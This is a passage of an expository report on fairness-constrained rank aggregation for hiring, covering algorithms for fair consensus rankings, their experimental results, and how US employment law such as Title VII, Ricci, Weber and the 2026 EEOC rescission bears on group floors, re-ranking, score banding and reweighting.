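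The faculty example shows how the algorithm can miss the optimum. Suppose the top four must contain two women and two men. The algorithm picks Amy and Molly, who have the best averages among the women, and Park and Lee, who have the best among the men. With the top four and the rest each in their best order, the Kemeny distance is 38. Choosing Kabir instead of Lee would reduce it to 36. Lee's average is slightly better, so choosing him avoids one disagreement across the cutoff, but it adds three within the two groups.

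Chakraborty and colleagues constructed inputs on which the algorithm does almost twice as badly as the optimum, so no analysis could improve its guarantee. They also give a more general algorithm with a factor of 2.881, which works for any fairness constraint as long as a program can find the closest fair ranking to a given one. It adds starting points to the simple method by taking evaluators three at a time, combining their majority preferences into a ranking, and making that ranking fair. If the three evaluators depart from the best ranking in different ways, taking the majority cancels out many of their differences. This partly answers the objection that the simple method relies on one person.

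### An exact solution for the top-k

The footrule is easier to minimize than the Kemeny distance because the amount Amy adds to it in second place does not depend on where anyone else goes. That amount is the sum of the differences between second place and the places the evaluators gave her. Without a fairness constraint, combining rankings under the footrule is therefore a standard problem of assigning people to places with the smallest total difference, and fast algorithms solve it exactly.

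In *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026), Chakraborty and colleagues show that this remains possible with floors and ceilings if the employer needs only a top-k list. They treat everyone off the list as tied in place k + 1. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if candidate i gets place j in the top k and 0 otherwise. The constraints require that each place go to exactly one candidate, that each candidate get at most one place, and that the number of candidates from each group stay between that group's floor and ceiling.

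Requiring whole numbers can make such a problem very slow to solve. A linear program allows fractions and can be solved quickly, but it might put half of one person and half of another in fourth place. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that fractions never produce a better list here, because the constraint matrix is totally unimodular, meaning that every square block formed from some of its rows and columns has a determinant of 0, 1 or −1.

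The possible solutions to a linear program form a solid with flat faces, and if the program has an optimum, it has one at a corner of that solid. The coordinates of a corner solve a set of equations, and Cramer's rule gives each coordinate as one determinant divided by another. The numerator is a whole number because every number in the constraints is whole, including the rounded floors and ceilings. The denominator is 1 or −1. Every corner therefore has whole-number coordinates and describes an actual list.

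The proof that the matrix has this property uses a known test. For any selection of its rows, it must be possible to sort them into two piles so that, in every column, the totals of the two piles differ by at most 1. Each variable xᵢⱼ appears in the row for candidate i, the row for place j and the row for the candidate's group. Put the group rows in the left pile and the place rows in the right. Put a candidate's row in the right pile if the selection includes the row for that candidate's group, and in the left pile if it does not. If all three rows are in the selection, the totals are 1 and 2, and if only two are, they land in opposite piles. (A floor uses the same row as a ceiling with the sign reversed, and does not affect the argument.)

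This proof requires each candidate to belong to exactly one group. An employer could meet this requirement by dividing applicants into intersectional groups. But separate constraints for race and for sex would put each variable in an additional row, and the sorting rule would no longer work. Chakraborty and colleagues leave overlapping groups to future research.

For the faculty committee, one optimal top four with two women and two men is Amy, Park, Molly, Kim. Its footrule distance to the committee's rankings is 146, the lowest possible even without the constraint.

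The exact method does not extend to a full ranking with a constraint on its top-k. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the natural matching problem for this task is NP-hard, but this does not settle whether the ranking problem itself is NP-hard. They give an algorithm that is at most a factor of 2 from the optimum, improving on the previous guarantee of 3. The algorithm uses the fact that, between any two rankings, the total number of places candidates move up equals the total number they move down, so the footrule distance is twice the upward movement.

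The algorithm chooses the fair top-k with the least upward movement, then arranges everyone else with as little upward movement as possible. Its top-k involves no more upward movement than the top-k of the best fair ranking, and therefore at most OPT, the total for that ranking. The rest of the list could be arranged by leaving people where the best fair ranking has them and putting anyone displaced from its top-k into a free place further down. The displaced people would then move up less than they do in the best fair ranking, so this arrangement also involves at most OPT. The algorithm's arrangement does at least as well, so its total is at most twice OPT.

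### What the experiments measured

None of the experiments on these algorithms used hiring data. Most used two sets of rankings. In one, 25 experts rank players for fantasy American football in each of 16 weeks of the 2019 season, and the protected groups are the league's two conferences. In the other, seven people rank 268 films in eight genres. In their conference summary, Chakraborty and colleagues suggest using the 2026 algorithms to shortlist job candidates, but they tested the algorithms on the same football players and films.

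Wei and colleagues compared the simple method with the true optimum under p-fairness. The simple method's Kemeny distance was 2.86 times the optimum with 10 football players and 2.01 times with 30. For films, the ratio fell from 1.90 with 10 films to 1.10 with 30. They also ran the methods on simulated data with up to a million items, or up to 10,000 rankings, to show that the methods are fast enough for very large problems.

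The 2025 algorithm outperformed the simple method in every test that Chakraborty and colleagues report, and it was almost optimal for football. On a smaller set of 58 films, it was noticeably worse than optimal when it ordered the two parts with a fast sorting algorithm, but extremely close to optimal when it ordered them exactly. This suggests that it had chosen the right films for the top and that most of the error came from the sorting.

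In 2026 Chakraborty and colleagues compared their new algorithm for full rankings with both earlier methods. These are the results under the footrule:

| Data | Distance above the optimum | Reduction compared with the 2025 algorithm | Reduction compared with the simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football players | At most 1% | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| Films | 2–3% | 5–11% | 13–15% |

On these figures, even the simple method was within about 12 per cent of the optimum for football, whereas Wei and colleagues found a factor of 2 or more. The experiments are not directly comparable, because one constrains a single cutoff and uses the footrule, while the other constrains every length and uses the Kemeny distance. The new algorithm was not designed for Kendall tau, but its result on that measure was still within 2 per cent of the 2025 algorithm's.

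These results are good evidence that the algorithms find nearly the best fair list, but poor evidence of how much a constraint would change an employer's ranking. Experts have no obvious reason to rank players from one football conference below those from the other, and when Wei and colleagues relaxed p-fairness slightly, the football rankings they tested already satisfied it. Groups of applicants can differ much more in their rankings, and a constraint then has to move more people. In the 2025 experiments, the distance of the best fair ranking rose as Chakraborty and colleagues raised the minimum for one group.

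### Lost agreement and lost performance

A fairness constraint can hurt an employer in two ways. The final list may agree less with the evaluators' rankings, and the people hired may do the job less well. The Kemeny distance measures only the loss of agreement.

For the faculty committee, p-fairness raises the Kemeny distance from 34 to 46. The list then overrules 17 per cent of the committee's 264 pairwise judgments instead of 13 per cent. Much of this cost comes from requiring balance at every length. If the university knows how many posts it has, it can require balance only there, with each sex getting half the places, rounded up or down:

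| Constraint | Lowest possible Kemeny distance |
|---|---|
| None | 34 |
| Balanced top 3 | 34 |
| Balanced top 4 | 36 |
| Balanced top 6 | 34 |
| Balanced top 8 | 40 |
| Balanced top 9 | 36 |
| p-fair at every length | 46 |

The Kemeny distance also counts changes in order among people who will all receive offers, or among people who will receive none. The effect on hiring depends on the number of posts. With four posts, the p-fair list replaces Abigail and Kim with Park and Kabir. The committee split two to two on every comparison between someone who loses a job and someone who gains one, so the university gives up nothing by its own judgment. With eight posts, Aaliyah replaces Damien, although all four committee members preferred Damien.

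With six posts, the unconstrained list already selects three women and three men, but p-fairness replaces Lee with Kabir, another man, although three of the four committee members preferred Lee. The constraint requires a second man by fourth place, and moving Kabir there adds the least disagreement with the members' rankings because they were evenly divided between him and Abigail. A constraint on sex can therefore change which men are hired without changing the number of men hired.

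Whether replacing Damien with Aaliyah makes the department worse depends on how well the committee's rankings predict performance. If they don't predict it at all, the university loses nothing on average, however much the Kemeny distance rises. The experiments cannot show whether fair rankings reduce performance, because they compare the final lists only with the input rankings. The researchers could have tested this with the football data, since players go on to score points, but they did not compare the points scored by the top players on the fair and unconstrained lists.

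### Fair rankings in front of real users

The best-known use of a fairness constraint in recruitment is LinkedIn's. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how the company reordered recruiters' candidate search results. LinkedIn wanted the shares of women and men near the top to reflect their shares among the people who matched the search. It corrected one model's ranking rather than combining several.

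LinkedIn tested the change by showing the reordered results to some recruiters and the usual results to others. The number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, and the company's business metrics did not change significantly. LinkedIn then extended the system to all users of its recruiting product. This test is more informative than an experiment on films because real recruiters used the lists. But the business metrics covered activity on the site, such as messages to candidates, so the test did not measure whether more women were hired or how well the people hired performed.

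DetConstSort, one of the algorithms in the LinkedIn paper, sets a minimum number of candidates from each group at every length of the list, but no maximum. Wei and colleagues applied it to the first committee member's ranking, using seniority as the protected characteristic. It reversed 12 pairs of candidates, although another list met the same minimums with eight reversals. DetConstSort also put two mid-career candidates in the top three, where p-fairness allows only one.

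An employer who reads a fair ranking may still choose unfairly. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested this with data from TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. They showed ranked lists of workers to participants who acted as employers and chose whom to hire. Fair ranking generally increased the selection of underrepresented candidates, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the type of job and the candidates' profiles.

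This matters less to an employer that makes offers strictly from the top of its list, as the city in the earlier example does, because the constraint then determines who gets the offers. A recruiter who browses a list can pass over anyone on it, so the constraint affects whom the recruiter sees, but the recruiter's own preferences can still produce unequal selection rates.

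## When is a fairness constraint itself unlawful unequal treatment?

If the university in the faculty example has eight posts to fill, p-fairness gives one to Aaliyah instead of Damien, although all four committee members preferred him. The program moves her up because she is a woman. Damien needs no statistics to sue for disparate treatment, since the program's instructions show why he lost. The university would need one of the few defences that Title VII offers.

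### What the statute forbids

Under section 2000e-2(l) of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in 1991, an employer may not adjust scores on "employment related tests" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, use different cutoffs on those grounds, or "otherwise alter the results". The main target was race norming. Judge Posner (2001), in *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago*, gives the example of a test on which Black candidates average 100 and white candidates 110. Adding ten points to every Black candidate's score would be race norming, even if the employer believed that the lower scorers could do the job just as well.

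In another version, which public employment offices used in the 1980s, each person's score was a percentile within their own racial group. Ranking two groups by within-group percentile always produces a p-fair list. If the employer takes everyone above some percentile, it takes the same fraction of each group, rounded down to whole people. Let f be the first group's share of the candidates, and let the rounding remove a fraction a of a person from the first group and b from the second. The first group's count then differs from its proportional share of the list by fb − (1 − f)a, which is always less than one person. P-fairness leaves the employer some freedom at each place, so a p-fair list need not match the percentile list. But an employer that imposes p-fairness by race on a ranking of test scores gets nearly the result that Congress banned.

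It is less clear whether the ban covers a merged list. The city in the earlier example combines a written test with three interviewers' rankings, and a constraint on the final list changes nobody's test score. A rejected candidate would argue that the test helped determine the order, so changing the order by sex alters the test's results. The faculty committee may not have used a test, but Damien could still rely on the general ban on refusing to hire someone because of sex.

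Under section 2000e-2(j), Title VII does not require preferential treatment to correct a numerical imbalance, but the section does not forbid such treatment. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court pointed out that Congress could have written "require or permit" and did not. The provision therefore doesn't make a fairness constraint unlawful, though it does defeat the argument that Title VII obliges employers to produce proportional lists.

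### Why New Haven lost

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court considered New Haven's decision to discard firefighters' test results, but the Court's reasoning also applies to a program that reorders results. The firefighters who sued argued that avoiding disparate impact could never justify a decision based on race. New Haven and the federal government argued that a good-faith belief was enough. The majority rejected both positions and held that an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact if it did not act.

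The racial gap in the exam results was not enough to justify discarding them. On the lieutenant's exam, 58 per cent of white candidates passed, compared with 32 per cent of Black and 20 per cent of Hispanic candidates, so both groups' pass rates were far below four-fifths of the white rate. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related, or that an equally valid alternative with less impact was available and the city would have refused to use it. A program that applies a constraint whenever the ratio of selection rates falls below 0.8 therefore acts on evidence that the Supreme Court found insufficient.

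The evidence that the exams were valid was fairly good. New Haven had paid a consultant $100,000 to develop them. The consultant's staff interviewed officers, rode with them on duty and wrote questions from training manuals, department procedures and other materials that the fire chief and assistant chief had approved. Two of the three assessors on every oral panel were members of minority groups. The city was entitled under the contract to a technical report on the exams' validity but never asked for it.

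New Haven suggested three alternatives, and the Court rejected them all. The first was to weight the written and oral exams 30/70 instead of 60/40, which would have let the city consider two Black candidates for lieutenant and one for captain. The Court found no evidence that the 30/70 weighting was equally valid, and added that changing the formula could well have violated section 2000e-2(l). The second was to group similar scores into bands, which the Court said would have violated that section if the city had done it to make minority scores look higher after reviewing the results. The third was to observe candidates performing typical tasks, but the record indicated that the city could not have used that method in 2003.

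The majority said that an employer designing a test may consider how to make it fair to people of every race, and may invite comments on it. But once the employer has announced its criteria and people have relied on them, it may not discard the results because of race. Frank Ricci, the dyslexic firefighter for whom the case is named, said he had spent more than $1,000 on study materials and on having them read aloud, and had studied 8 to 13 hours a day.

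An employer probably cannot make a fairness constraint lawful just by adopting it before anyone applies. Early adoption avoids upsetting applicants' expectations, but the constraint still uses each person's group to rank them. The Supreme Court allowed employers to design a procedure that treats people alike, and a rule that assigns places by race or sex does not treat them alike.

The strong-basis defence is also a poor fit for a fairness constraint. Evidence that a test is invalid is a reason to replace it, but re-ranking keeps it in use. A constraint on the final list also may not prevent liability, because under *Teal* the women whom the city's screening model rejected can sue even if the final ten are balanced. The city could therefore hardly argue that it needed the constraint to avoid their claims. The Court also rejected banding under section 2000e-2(l) without suggesting that a strong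 basis in evidence would have excused it.

The *Ricci* majority added that New Haven could defend a later disparate-impact suit by showing that it would have been liable for disparate treatment if it had discarded the results. But an employer that leaves its results unchanged cannot count on *Ricci* to protect its list. In 2011, a federal appeals court let Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter, pursue a disparate-impact claim over the 60/40 weighting.

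### Voluntary affirmative action plans

Two older decisions allow some group preferences that *Ricci* might seem to forbid. In *Weber*, an aluminium company and a union reserved half of the places in a training programme for Black employees. Black people made up 39 per cent of the area's workforce but less than 2 per cent of the plant's skilled craft workers. Brian Weber, a white employee, lost a place to Black colleagues with less seniority. The Supreme Court upheld the plan, which was temporary and did not require dismissing any white workers.

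*Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) is closer to a ranking problem. A county agency in California had 238 skilled craft posts, none held by a woman. Paul Johnson and Diane Joyce applied for a job as a road dispatcher, and scored 75 and 73 respectively in an interview. The agency chose Joyce, treating her sex as one factor among several. The Supreme Court upheld the decision, which the agency had made under an affirmative action plan that set no fixed number of places for women. The agency had not changed either score. Its rules let it appoint anyone on the list of eligible candidates, which an employer that must make offers in rank order cannot do.

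In *Officers for Justice v. Civil Service Commission* (1992), Judge Wallace summarises both decisions as requiring a "manifest imbalance" in a traditionally segregated type of job. A plan must also avoid unnecessary harm to other workers. A fairness constraint does not meet these conditions by itself. To show an imbalance, an employer has to compare its workforce with the people qualified for the job, and a group can be scarce at the top of one list without being scarce in the workforce.

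The plan also has to end, and Posner shows why with a workforce of 1,000, of whom 100 are Black, in a labour market that is 25 per cent Black. Half of each group retires, and the employer hires 500 replacements, 40 per cent of them Black, to reach its target of 25 per cent. It then hires in proportion to the labour market, but once the remaining older workers have retired and been replaced, 325 of the 1,000 employees are Black. A hiring floor set above a group's share of the labour market can thus push the group's share of the workforce past the target even after the employer removes the floor.

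Public employers must also meet a constitutional test. In Billish v. City of Chicago, the city had promoted firefighters out of rank order to meet a 25 per cent goal for minority promotions. The court wrote that the Equal Protection Clause forbids racial preferences by states, whichever race they favour. Yet in 2001 Judge Posner upheld promotions under another part of Chicago's programme. The plaintiffs conceded that the fire department had deliberately discriminated until the 1980s, and the plan raised the Black share of promotions to captain from 14 to 20 per cent. A city without that history would have much less chance of justifying a racial floor, especially since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard.

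### *Ames* and the end of the federal guidelines

Some courts used to require more proof from majority-group plaintiffs than from other plaintiffs. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said the Ohio Department of Youth Services had promoted a lesbian woman instead of her and then given her job to a gay man. The lower courts required her to show "background circumstances" suggesting that the department was the unusual employer that discriminates against the majority. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. Damien therefore has to meet the same standard as a woman who claims that a university passed her over for a man.

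On June 29, 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action and a related chapter of its compliance manual. The EEOC (2026) announced the decision the next day, saying that the guidelines conflicted with Title VII and later Supreme Court decisions. According to Djuric (2026), the agency relied partly on *Ames*. DirectEmployers (2026) reports that the rescission took effect on July 6 and that the agency did not invite public comment first because it classified the rescission as an interpretive rule.

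Employers lost a legal defence when the EEOC rescinded its affirmative action guidelines. The guidelines let an employer adopt a plan if its own analysis found an actual or potential adverse impact, effects of past discrimination, or an artificially limited pool of candidates. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* explains that an employer that followed them in good faith could potentially avoid liability under Title VII. The defence may still be available for decisions made before the rescission, but not for later ones, so an employer that finds a skewed list today can no longer rely on the guidelines to defend a plan.

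Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) notes that *Weber* and *Johnson* remain in force because only the Supreme Court can overrule them. *Ames* did not overrule them. It concerned what a plaintiff must prove, and the department had no affirmative action plan to defend. But its principle that Title VII protects every individual equally is hard to reconcile with *Weber*, and the Court could build on it to overrule the older cases. An employer that adopts a plan now also risks attention from the EEOC. HR Dive (2026) reports that the agency's enforcement priorities through 2029 include diversity programmes and job advertisements that encourage particular groups to apply. The National Women's Law Center accused the agency of trying to deter employers from taking lawful steps.

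### Can an employer treat close scores as equal?

Score banding offers a way to promote more members of a group without claiming that a lower score is better. San Francisco proposed it after its 1989 police promotion exams had an adverse impact on minorities. Any test measures ability with some error. If s is the standard deviation of the scores and r the test's reliability, the standard error of measurement is

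s√(1 − r).

The city multiplied this by 1.96 to get a band of 4 points for sergeants and 5.48 for assistant inspectors. It treated all candidates whose scores fell within that many points of the highest remaining score as equal. When it promoted the top scorer, it moved the top of the band down to the next highest score. The first band for sergeants held 52 of the 747 candidates.

The band was arguably too narrow. Two candidates' scores both contain error, so the error in the difference between them is larger by a factor of √2. The city would have needed a gap of about 5.7 points to be 95 per cent sure that two sergeants' scores reflected different abilities. The police union objected that the candidate with the higher score is still more likely to be the better one. Wallace accepted the trial court's answer that considering other qualifications within a band could make the city more likely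 to promote the best people.

San Francisco first planned to use race as the only criterion within a band, but the trial judge rejected the plan. The city then added professional conduct, education, and training and experience, keeping race as one factor, and the appeals court approved. However, the city was acting under a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces, and nobody disputed its history of discrimination. The union also raised section 2000e-2(l) too late for the court to consider it.

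Posner addressed that section nine years later and held that banding is not in itself race norming, since a school does much the same when it replaces marks out of 100 with letter grades. He added that banding adopted to make lower Black scores seem higher would be race norming, and the Supreme Court quoted that statement with approval in *Ricci*. An employer can therefore use bands that reflect measurement error if it adopts them for that reason, but it probably breaks the law if it chooses their width to include members of a particular group.

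Rank aggregation also produces ties. In the faculty example, six consensus rankings fit the committee's views equally well and differ only in Park's place. The university may choose among them by lot or by average place. If it chooses one with Park in the top three because he is a man, sex has determined who gets the third post. That choice does not increase the Kemeny distance, but under Title VII a plaintiff need only show that sex was a motivating factor. Only a plan like the one in *Johnson* would give the university a good answer to that claim.

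### Changing the weights after seeing the results

An employer can also change the group balance of a list by adjusting how much weight each evaluator gets, without using anyone's group membership in the ranking. Court decisions conflict on whether this is lawful.

In 1983 San Francisco tested police officers for promotion with a multiple-choice test, a writing test and an oral exam. For sergeants, these counted for 41, 29 and 30 per cent. The results had a substantial adverse impact on minorities, so in June 1984 the city changed the weights to put more minority candidates in the top group. The law review comment *What a Long Strange Trip It's Been* describes a 1987 opinion, later withdrawn, in which the appeals court held that the rescoring violated Title VII. In the final opinion, *San Francisco Police Officers' Association v. City and County of San Francisco* (1989), Judge Noonan held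 that the city had discriminated by race and sex in violation of its consent decree.

Noonan did not think the officers who did well under the first weights had a right to promotion, because the city had never validated the exams. The victims were all the white male test-takers the city passed over under the new weights. The court did not remove anyone already promoted, because those officers had done nothing wrong.

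Ten years later, another appeals court reached the opposite result on different facts. Nassau County, New York, gave more than 25,000 police applicants a test with 25 sections. Experts then compared several combinations of sections and recommended using nine sections that together predicted performance well enough and had less impact on minorities. They rejected another combination with even less impact because it was less valid. Judge Keith upheld the county's choice in *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999). The experts had considered race in choosing the sections, but the county scored every applicant the same way.

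The two decisions can be partly reconciled. San Francisco had announced one set of weights and then replaced it, whereas Nassau County had not settled on a scoring method when it gave the test. The county also weighed validity against impact, with a court's approval. But *Ricci* weakens *Hayden*. The trial judge in *Ricci* had reasoned, much as Keith did, that wanting to avoid a disparate impact is not an intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court replied that this reasoning considered the city's objective but ignored what the city had done. An employer that picks weights after seeing how its current applicants did cannot safely rely on *Hayden*.

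### When does awareness of race become discrimination?

Scholars disagree about how much of this law applies to algorithms. Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that the first question should be whether a race-aware design discriminates at all, whereas many writers start by asking whether affirmative action law can excuse it. Building a model involves many choices, such as what outcome to predict and which data to use, and a developer can consider race in some of them without treating any applicant worse. Those choices would need no special justification.

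Jason Bent, in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), accepts the label "affirmative action" and argues that both Title VII and the Constitution permit some of it. Deborah Hellman, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), argues that developers overestimate the legal barriers to using race in an algorithm. If a feature predicts performance well for one group and badly for another, a program that takes group membership into account can weight the feature correctly for each, which may be both fairer and more accurate.

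Of the three, Kim's position fits *Ricci* best, because the majority expressly allowed employers to consider race when designing a test. Bent's conclusion depends more on *Weber* and *Johnson*, and is riskier to act on now that the EEOC has withdrawn its guidelines. Hellman's proposal conflicts with the wording of section 2000e-2(l) when the algorithm scores an employment test. If two people give the same answers but receive different scores because of their race, the statute makes no exception for improved accuracy.

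One common compromise is to use group membership while training a model but withhold it when the model ranks applicants. Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley criticised this in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018). They simulated an employer that had hired on work experience alone, with men having more experience on average. A model trained to equalise hiring rates, without access to applicants' sex when it made decisions, began to favour long hair as a proxy for sex. This helped some long-haired men and led the model to reject some short-haired women whom the original rule would have hired. Applying the same rule to every applicant therefore does not prove that a model ignores sex, and a court could reasonably ask why hair length had any weight.

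The contrary view is that any change an employer makes to alter the racial balance is discrimination, even if it applies one rule to everyone. The plaintiffs in *Hayden* took this position. Justice Scalia supported it in a separate opinion in *Ricci*, arguing that an employer that avoids a quota but designs its hiring practices to reach the same numbers still discriminates, "just one step up the chain". The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion relies heavily on his argument. The text of Title VII gives the argument some support, since it protects an employer's use of ability tests only if the employer did not design them to discriminate.

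But no other justice joined Scalia's opinion, and the majority opinion he joined allowed race-conscious design. The contrary view also makes it hard to comply with the rest of Title VII. On that view, an employer that replaced a test after discovering that it was invalid and excluded women would be acting because of sex, yet the employer is supposed to replace such a test under the disparate-impact provisions. The argument against a change is stronger when the employer gives up validity to reach a particular number, because the number is then the only plausible reason for the change.

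### Five designs for a hiring list

The table gives the likely answer for a private employer that has no valid affirmative action plan.

| Design | Does a person's group affect their own place? | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Group floor in the top-k | Yes, when the floor changes the list | Unlawful |
| Re-ranking by group | Yes | Unlawful |
| Exposure target by group | Yes | Unlawful if the list decides offers, less certain if it only affects who is seen |
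| Weights chosen after looking at group outcomes, then applied to all | No | Depends mainly on timing and validity |
| Group data used only for testing | No | Lawful |

If the city's merged list puts seven men and three women in the top ten, a floor of five women excludes two identifiable men who would otherwise have been hired. They can sue under the general ban on disparate treatment, and perhaps under section 2000e-2(l) as well. A plan that satisfies *Weber* is the city's best defence under Title VII, but as a public employer it also has to satisfy the Constitution. When the list already meets the floor, as the faculty ranking does with six posts, the constraint changes nothing. A floor for a group that the statute does not protect, such as junior academics, is not disparate treatment under Title VII, although it could disadvantage older applicants.

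Re-ranking has the same problem at every cutoff. The greedy algorithm for p-fairness in effect draws from separate lists of men and women. Chicago's fire department similarly used separate lists by race after a 1986 promotion test. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Biondo v. City of Chicago*, a jury found in 2000 that the department had discriminated, and later juries awarded 19 firefighters about $5.1 million. An appeals court vacated the damages in 2004.

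Re-ranking can also harm someone of the same sex as the person who benefits, as when Lee loses a post to Kabir, another man, under p-fairness. Lee's claim would be unusual, and he would have to show that sex caused his loss. But Title VII protects individuals, so his claim would not fail just because another man got the post.

An exposure target amounts to re-ranking if the employer makes offers from the top of the list. Drawing at random from several rankings does not remove the unequal treatment, because the program still uses sex to set each person's chances. Making exposure proportional to a group's average relevance, as Singh and Joachims propose, does not remove it either, because a candidate's place then depends partly on the relevance of other people of the same sex.

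The answer is less certain when a website changes the order in which recruiters see profiles. A person who appears lower in search results has not necessarily lost a job, and may find it hard to prove harm. But if the website counts as an employment agency, Title VII forbids it to "classify or refer" people by race or sex. An employer has a stronger legal position when it widens its advertising before anyone applies. In *Ricci*, the majority did not question efforts to give all groups a fair opportunity to apply, although the EEOC now objects to some advertisements aimed at particular groups.

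For **evaluator weights**, the date of the decision matters most. Suppose an employer wants to swap the weights of the test and the panel, which nearly closed the gap between men and women in the earlier example. It can rely on *Ricci*, which protects the design stage, if it makes the swap using last year's results, has evidence that the new weights predict performance as well as the old ones, and announces them before this year's applicants apply. If it waits until it has this year's results but has not yet set any weights, its best authority is *Hayden*. If it replaces weights that it has already announced, it repeats what San Francisco did in 1984. The same applies to changing the aggregation rule, for example from average places to a Kemeny consensus after comparing how many women each would select.

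Testing for disparate impact is the safest use of group data, because it changes nobody's place in the ranking. The Uniform Guidelines direct employers to keep records of impact, and the Supreme Court wrote that the disparity compelled New Haven "to take a hard look at the examinations". Venable also treats monitoring workforce data as a different kind of risk from reserving opportunities. But if an employer tests the current list, dislikes the result and reruns the merger with another rule, the test records become evidence of why it changed the list. The employer can reduce that risk by keeping group data away from the people who rank current applicants and using what it learns to redesign the next round. If the test reveals a serious fault in the current procedure, waiting for the next round is also risky, because the rejected applicants may already have a disparate-impact claim. The employer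 then has to investigate whether the procedure is valid before it decides whether to use the list.

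## Can unequal impact be reduced without using group membership in the ranking?

An employer can also reduce disparate impact by changing its procedure for everyone, for example by giving less weight to a test on which one group does badly. The ranking program does not read anyone's race or sex. Title VII gives employers a reason to look for such changes, because a plaintiff can still win at the third step of a disparate impact case by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the employer's purpose.

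The statute does not specify how effective the alternative must be. It adopts the law as it stood before *Wards Cove*, which Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) describe as unclear in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. In *Watson*, Justice O'Connor wrote that an alternative must be equally effective and that its cost matters, but she did not speak for a majority. A majority adopted her view in *Wards Cove*, which Congress then overturned. Black and colleagues infer that an alternative need not perform identically and may cost the employer something. Lower courts have since required an "equally effective" or "equally valid" alternative, while the EEOC's withdrawn 2023 guidance called only for a "comparably effective" one.

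### What an employer can change

Replacing an input can greatly reduce the gap between groups. De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2007), in *Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact*, cite a study by Pulakos and Schmitt in which groups differed by 1.03 standard deviations on a verbal ability test. Adding a structured interview, a biographical questionnaire and a test of judgment in work situations reduced the gap to 0.63. Using only those three reduced it to 0.23.

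Changing the aggregation rule can change who is hired even if the evaluators' rankings stay the same. In the earlier four-candidate example, the Kemeny consensus put two men (A and B) above two women (C and D). Suppose the employer instead counts how many evaluators put each candidate in their top two. A and C get two votes each, B and D get one each, and the employer hires a man and a woman. This count doesn't reflect that two of the three evaluators preferred B to C, so the employer would need a reason to think that it identifies good workers at least as well as the Kemeny consensus.

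An employer can also let more people through an early stage. The city's screening model passed 70 of 200 men and 30 of 200 women. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, passing 200 people instead of 100 would let through about 126 men and 74 women. The ratio of selection rates would rise from 0.43 to 0.59, but the city would have to test twice as many people.

Wide score bands work in a similar way at the end of the process. In the earlier example of 20 posts, 90 men and 80 women passed the test, but 15 of the 20 highest scorers were men. If the employer treated everyone who passed as equal and drew lots, it would hire about nine women on average instead of five. It would also lose any information about performance in the scores above the pass mark. *Designing Pareto-Optimal Selection Systems* offers a way to jointly choose the inputs, their weights, the order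 of the stages and the number of people kept at each stage, since changing one affects the others.

### How the weight on a test affects hiring

Suppose an employer hires 15 per cent of its applicants, of whom three-quarters are white and a quarter are Black. It ranks them by a weighted total of their scores on a cognitive ability test and a conscientiousness questionnaire. De Corte and colleagues take typical figures for both from earlier research. The test correlates 0.30 with performance on the job's tasks, and white applicants average 1 standard deviation higher on it than Black applicants. The questionnaire correlates only 0.18 with task performance, but the gap is just 0.09 standard deviations. Scores on the two are uncorrelated, and white workers average 0.21 standard deviations higher than Black workers on measured task performance.

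If both inputs are measured in standard deviations and the test has weight w, the validity of the total (its correlation with performance) is

(0.30w + 0.18(1 − w)) / √(w² + (1 − w)²),

and the gap between the groups is

(1.00w + 0.09(1 − w)) / √(w² + (1 − w)²).

The denominator is the standard deviation of the weighted total. If scores are normally distributed, these two numbers determine who is hired and how well they are expected to perform.

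| Weight on the test | Validity | Average performance of those hired | Black selection rate ÷ white selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| 62.5% | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 25% | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 0% | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.87 |

Performance, measured in standard deviations above the average applicant, peaks when the test counts for 62.5 per cent of the combined score. An employer that gives the test 75 per cent could switch to 50 per cent and expect equally good workers, while hiring about 12 Black applicants instead of 8 for every 1,000 people who apply. The lower weight is a less discriminatory alternative even by the strictest standard.

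An employer whose weighting already maximizes expected performance must give up some performance to reduce unequal impact, but small changes in the test's weight near that maximum have little effect on performance. Lowering the weight from 62.5 to 50 per cent reduces expected performance by about 2.5 per cent and raises the number of Black hires by 29 per cent. Reaching the four-fifths ratio would require lowering the weight to about 5 per cent, which would reduce expected performance by 44 per cent.

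### Pareto-optimal weights

With more inputs, trial and error can easily miss the best weights. De Corte and colleagues wrote a program that finds the Pareto-optimal weights, which can't be changed to improve either expected performance or the selection-rate ratio without worsening the other. They applied it to the two inputs above plus a structured interview and a biographical questionnaire, and measured performance more broadly.

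The weights that best predicted performance gave an expected performance of 0.78 and a ratio of 0.30. Giving up 5 per cent of that performance raised the ratio to 0.48 and the number of minority hires by 51 per cent. The test's weight fell from 28 to 9 per cent, and most of the difference went to the interview. Raising the ratio to 0.80 again caused a large loss, with expected performance falling to 0.47. The weights also had to be chosen carefully, because sets that gave a ratio of 0.48 had expected performance ranging from 0.52 to 0.74.

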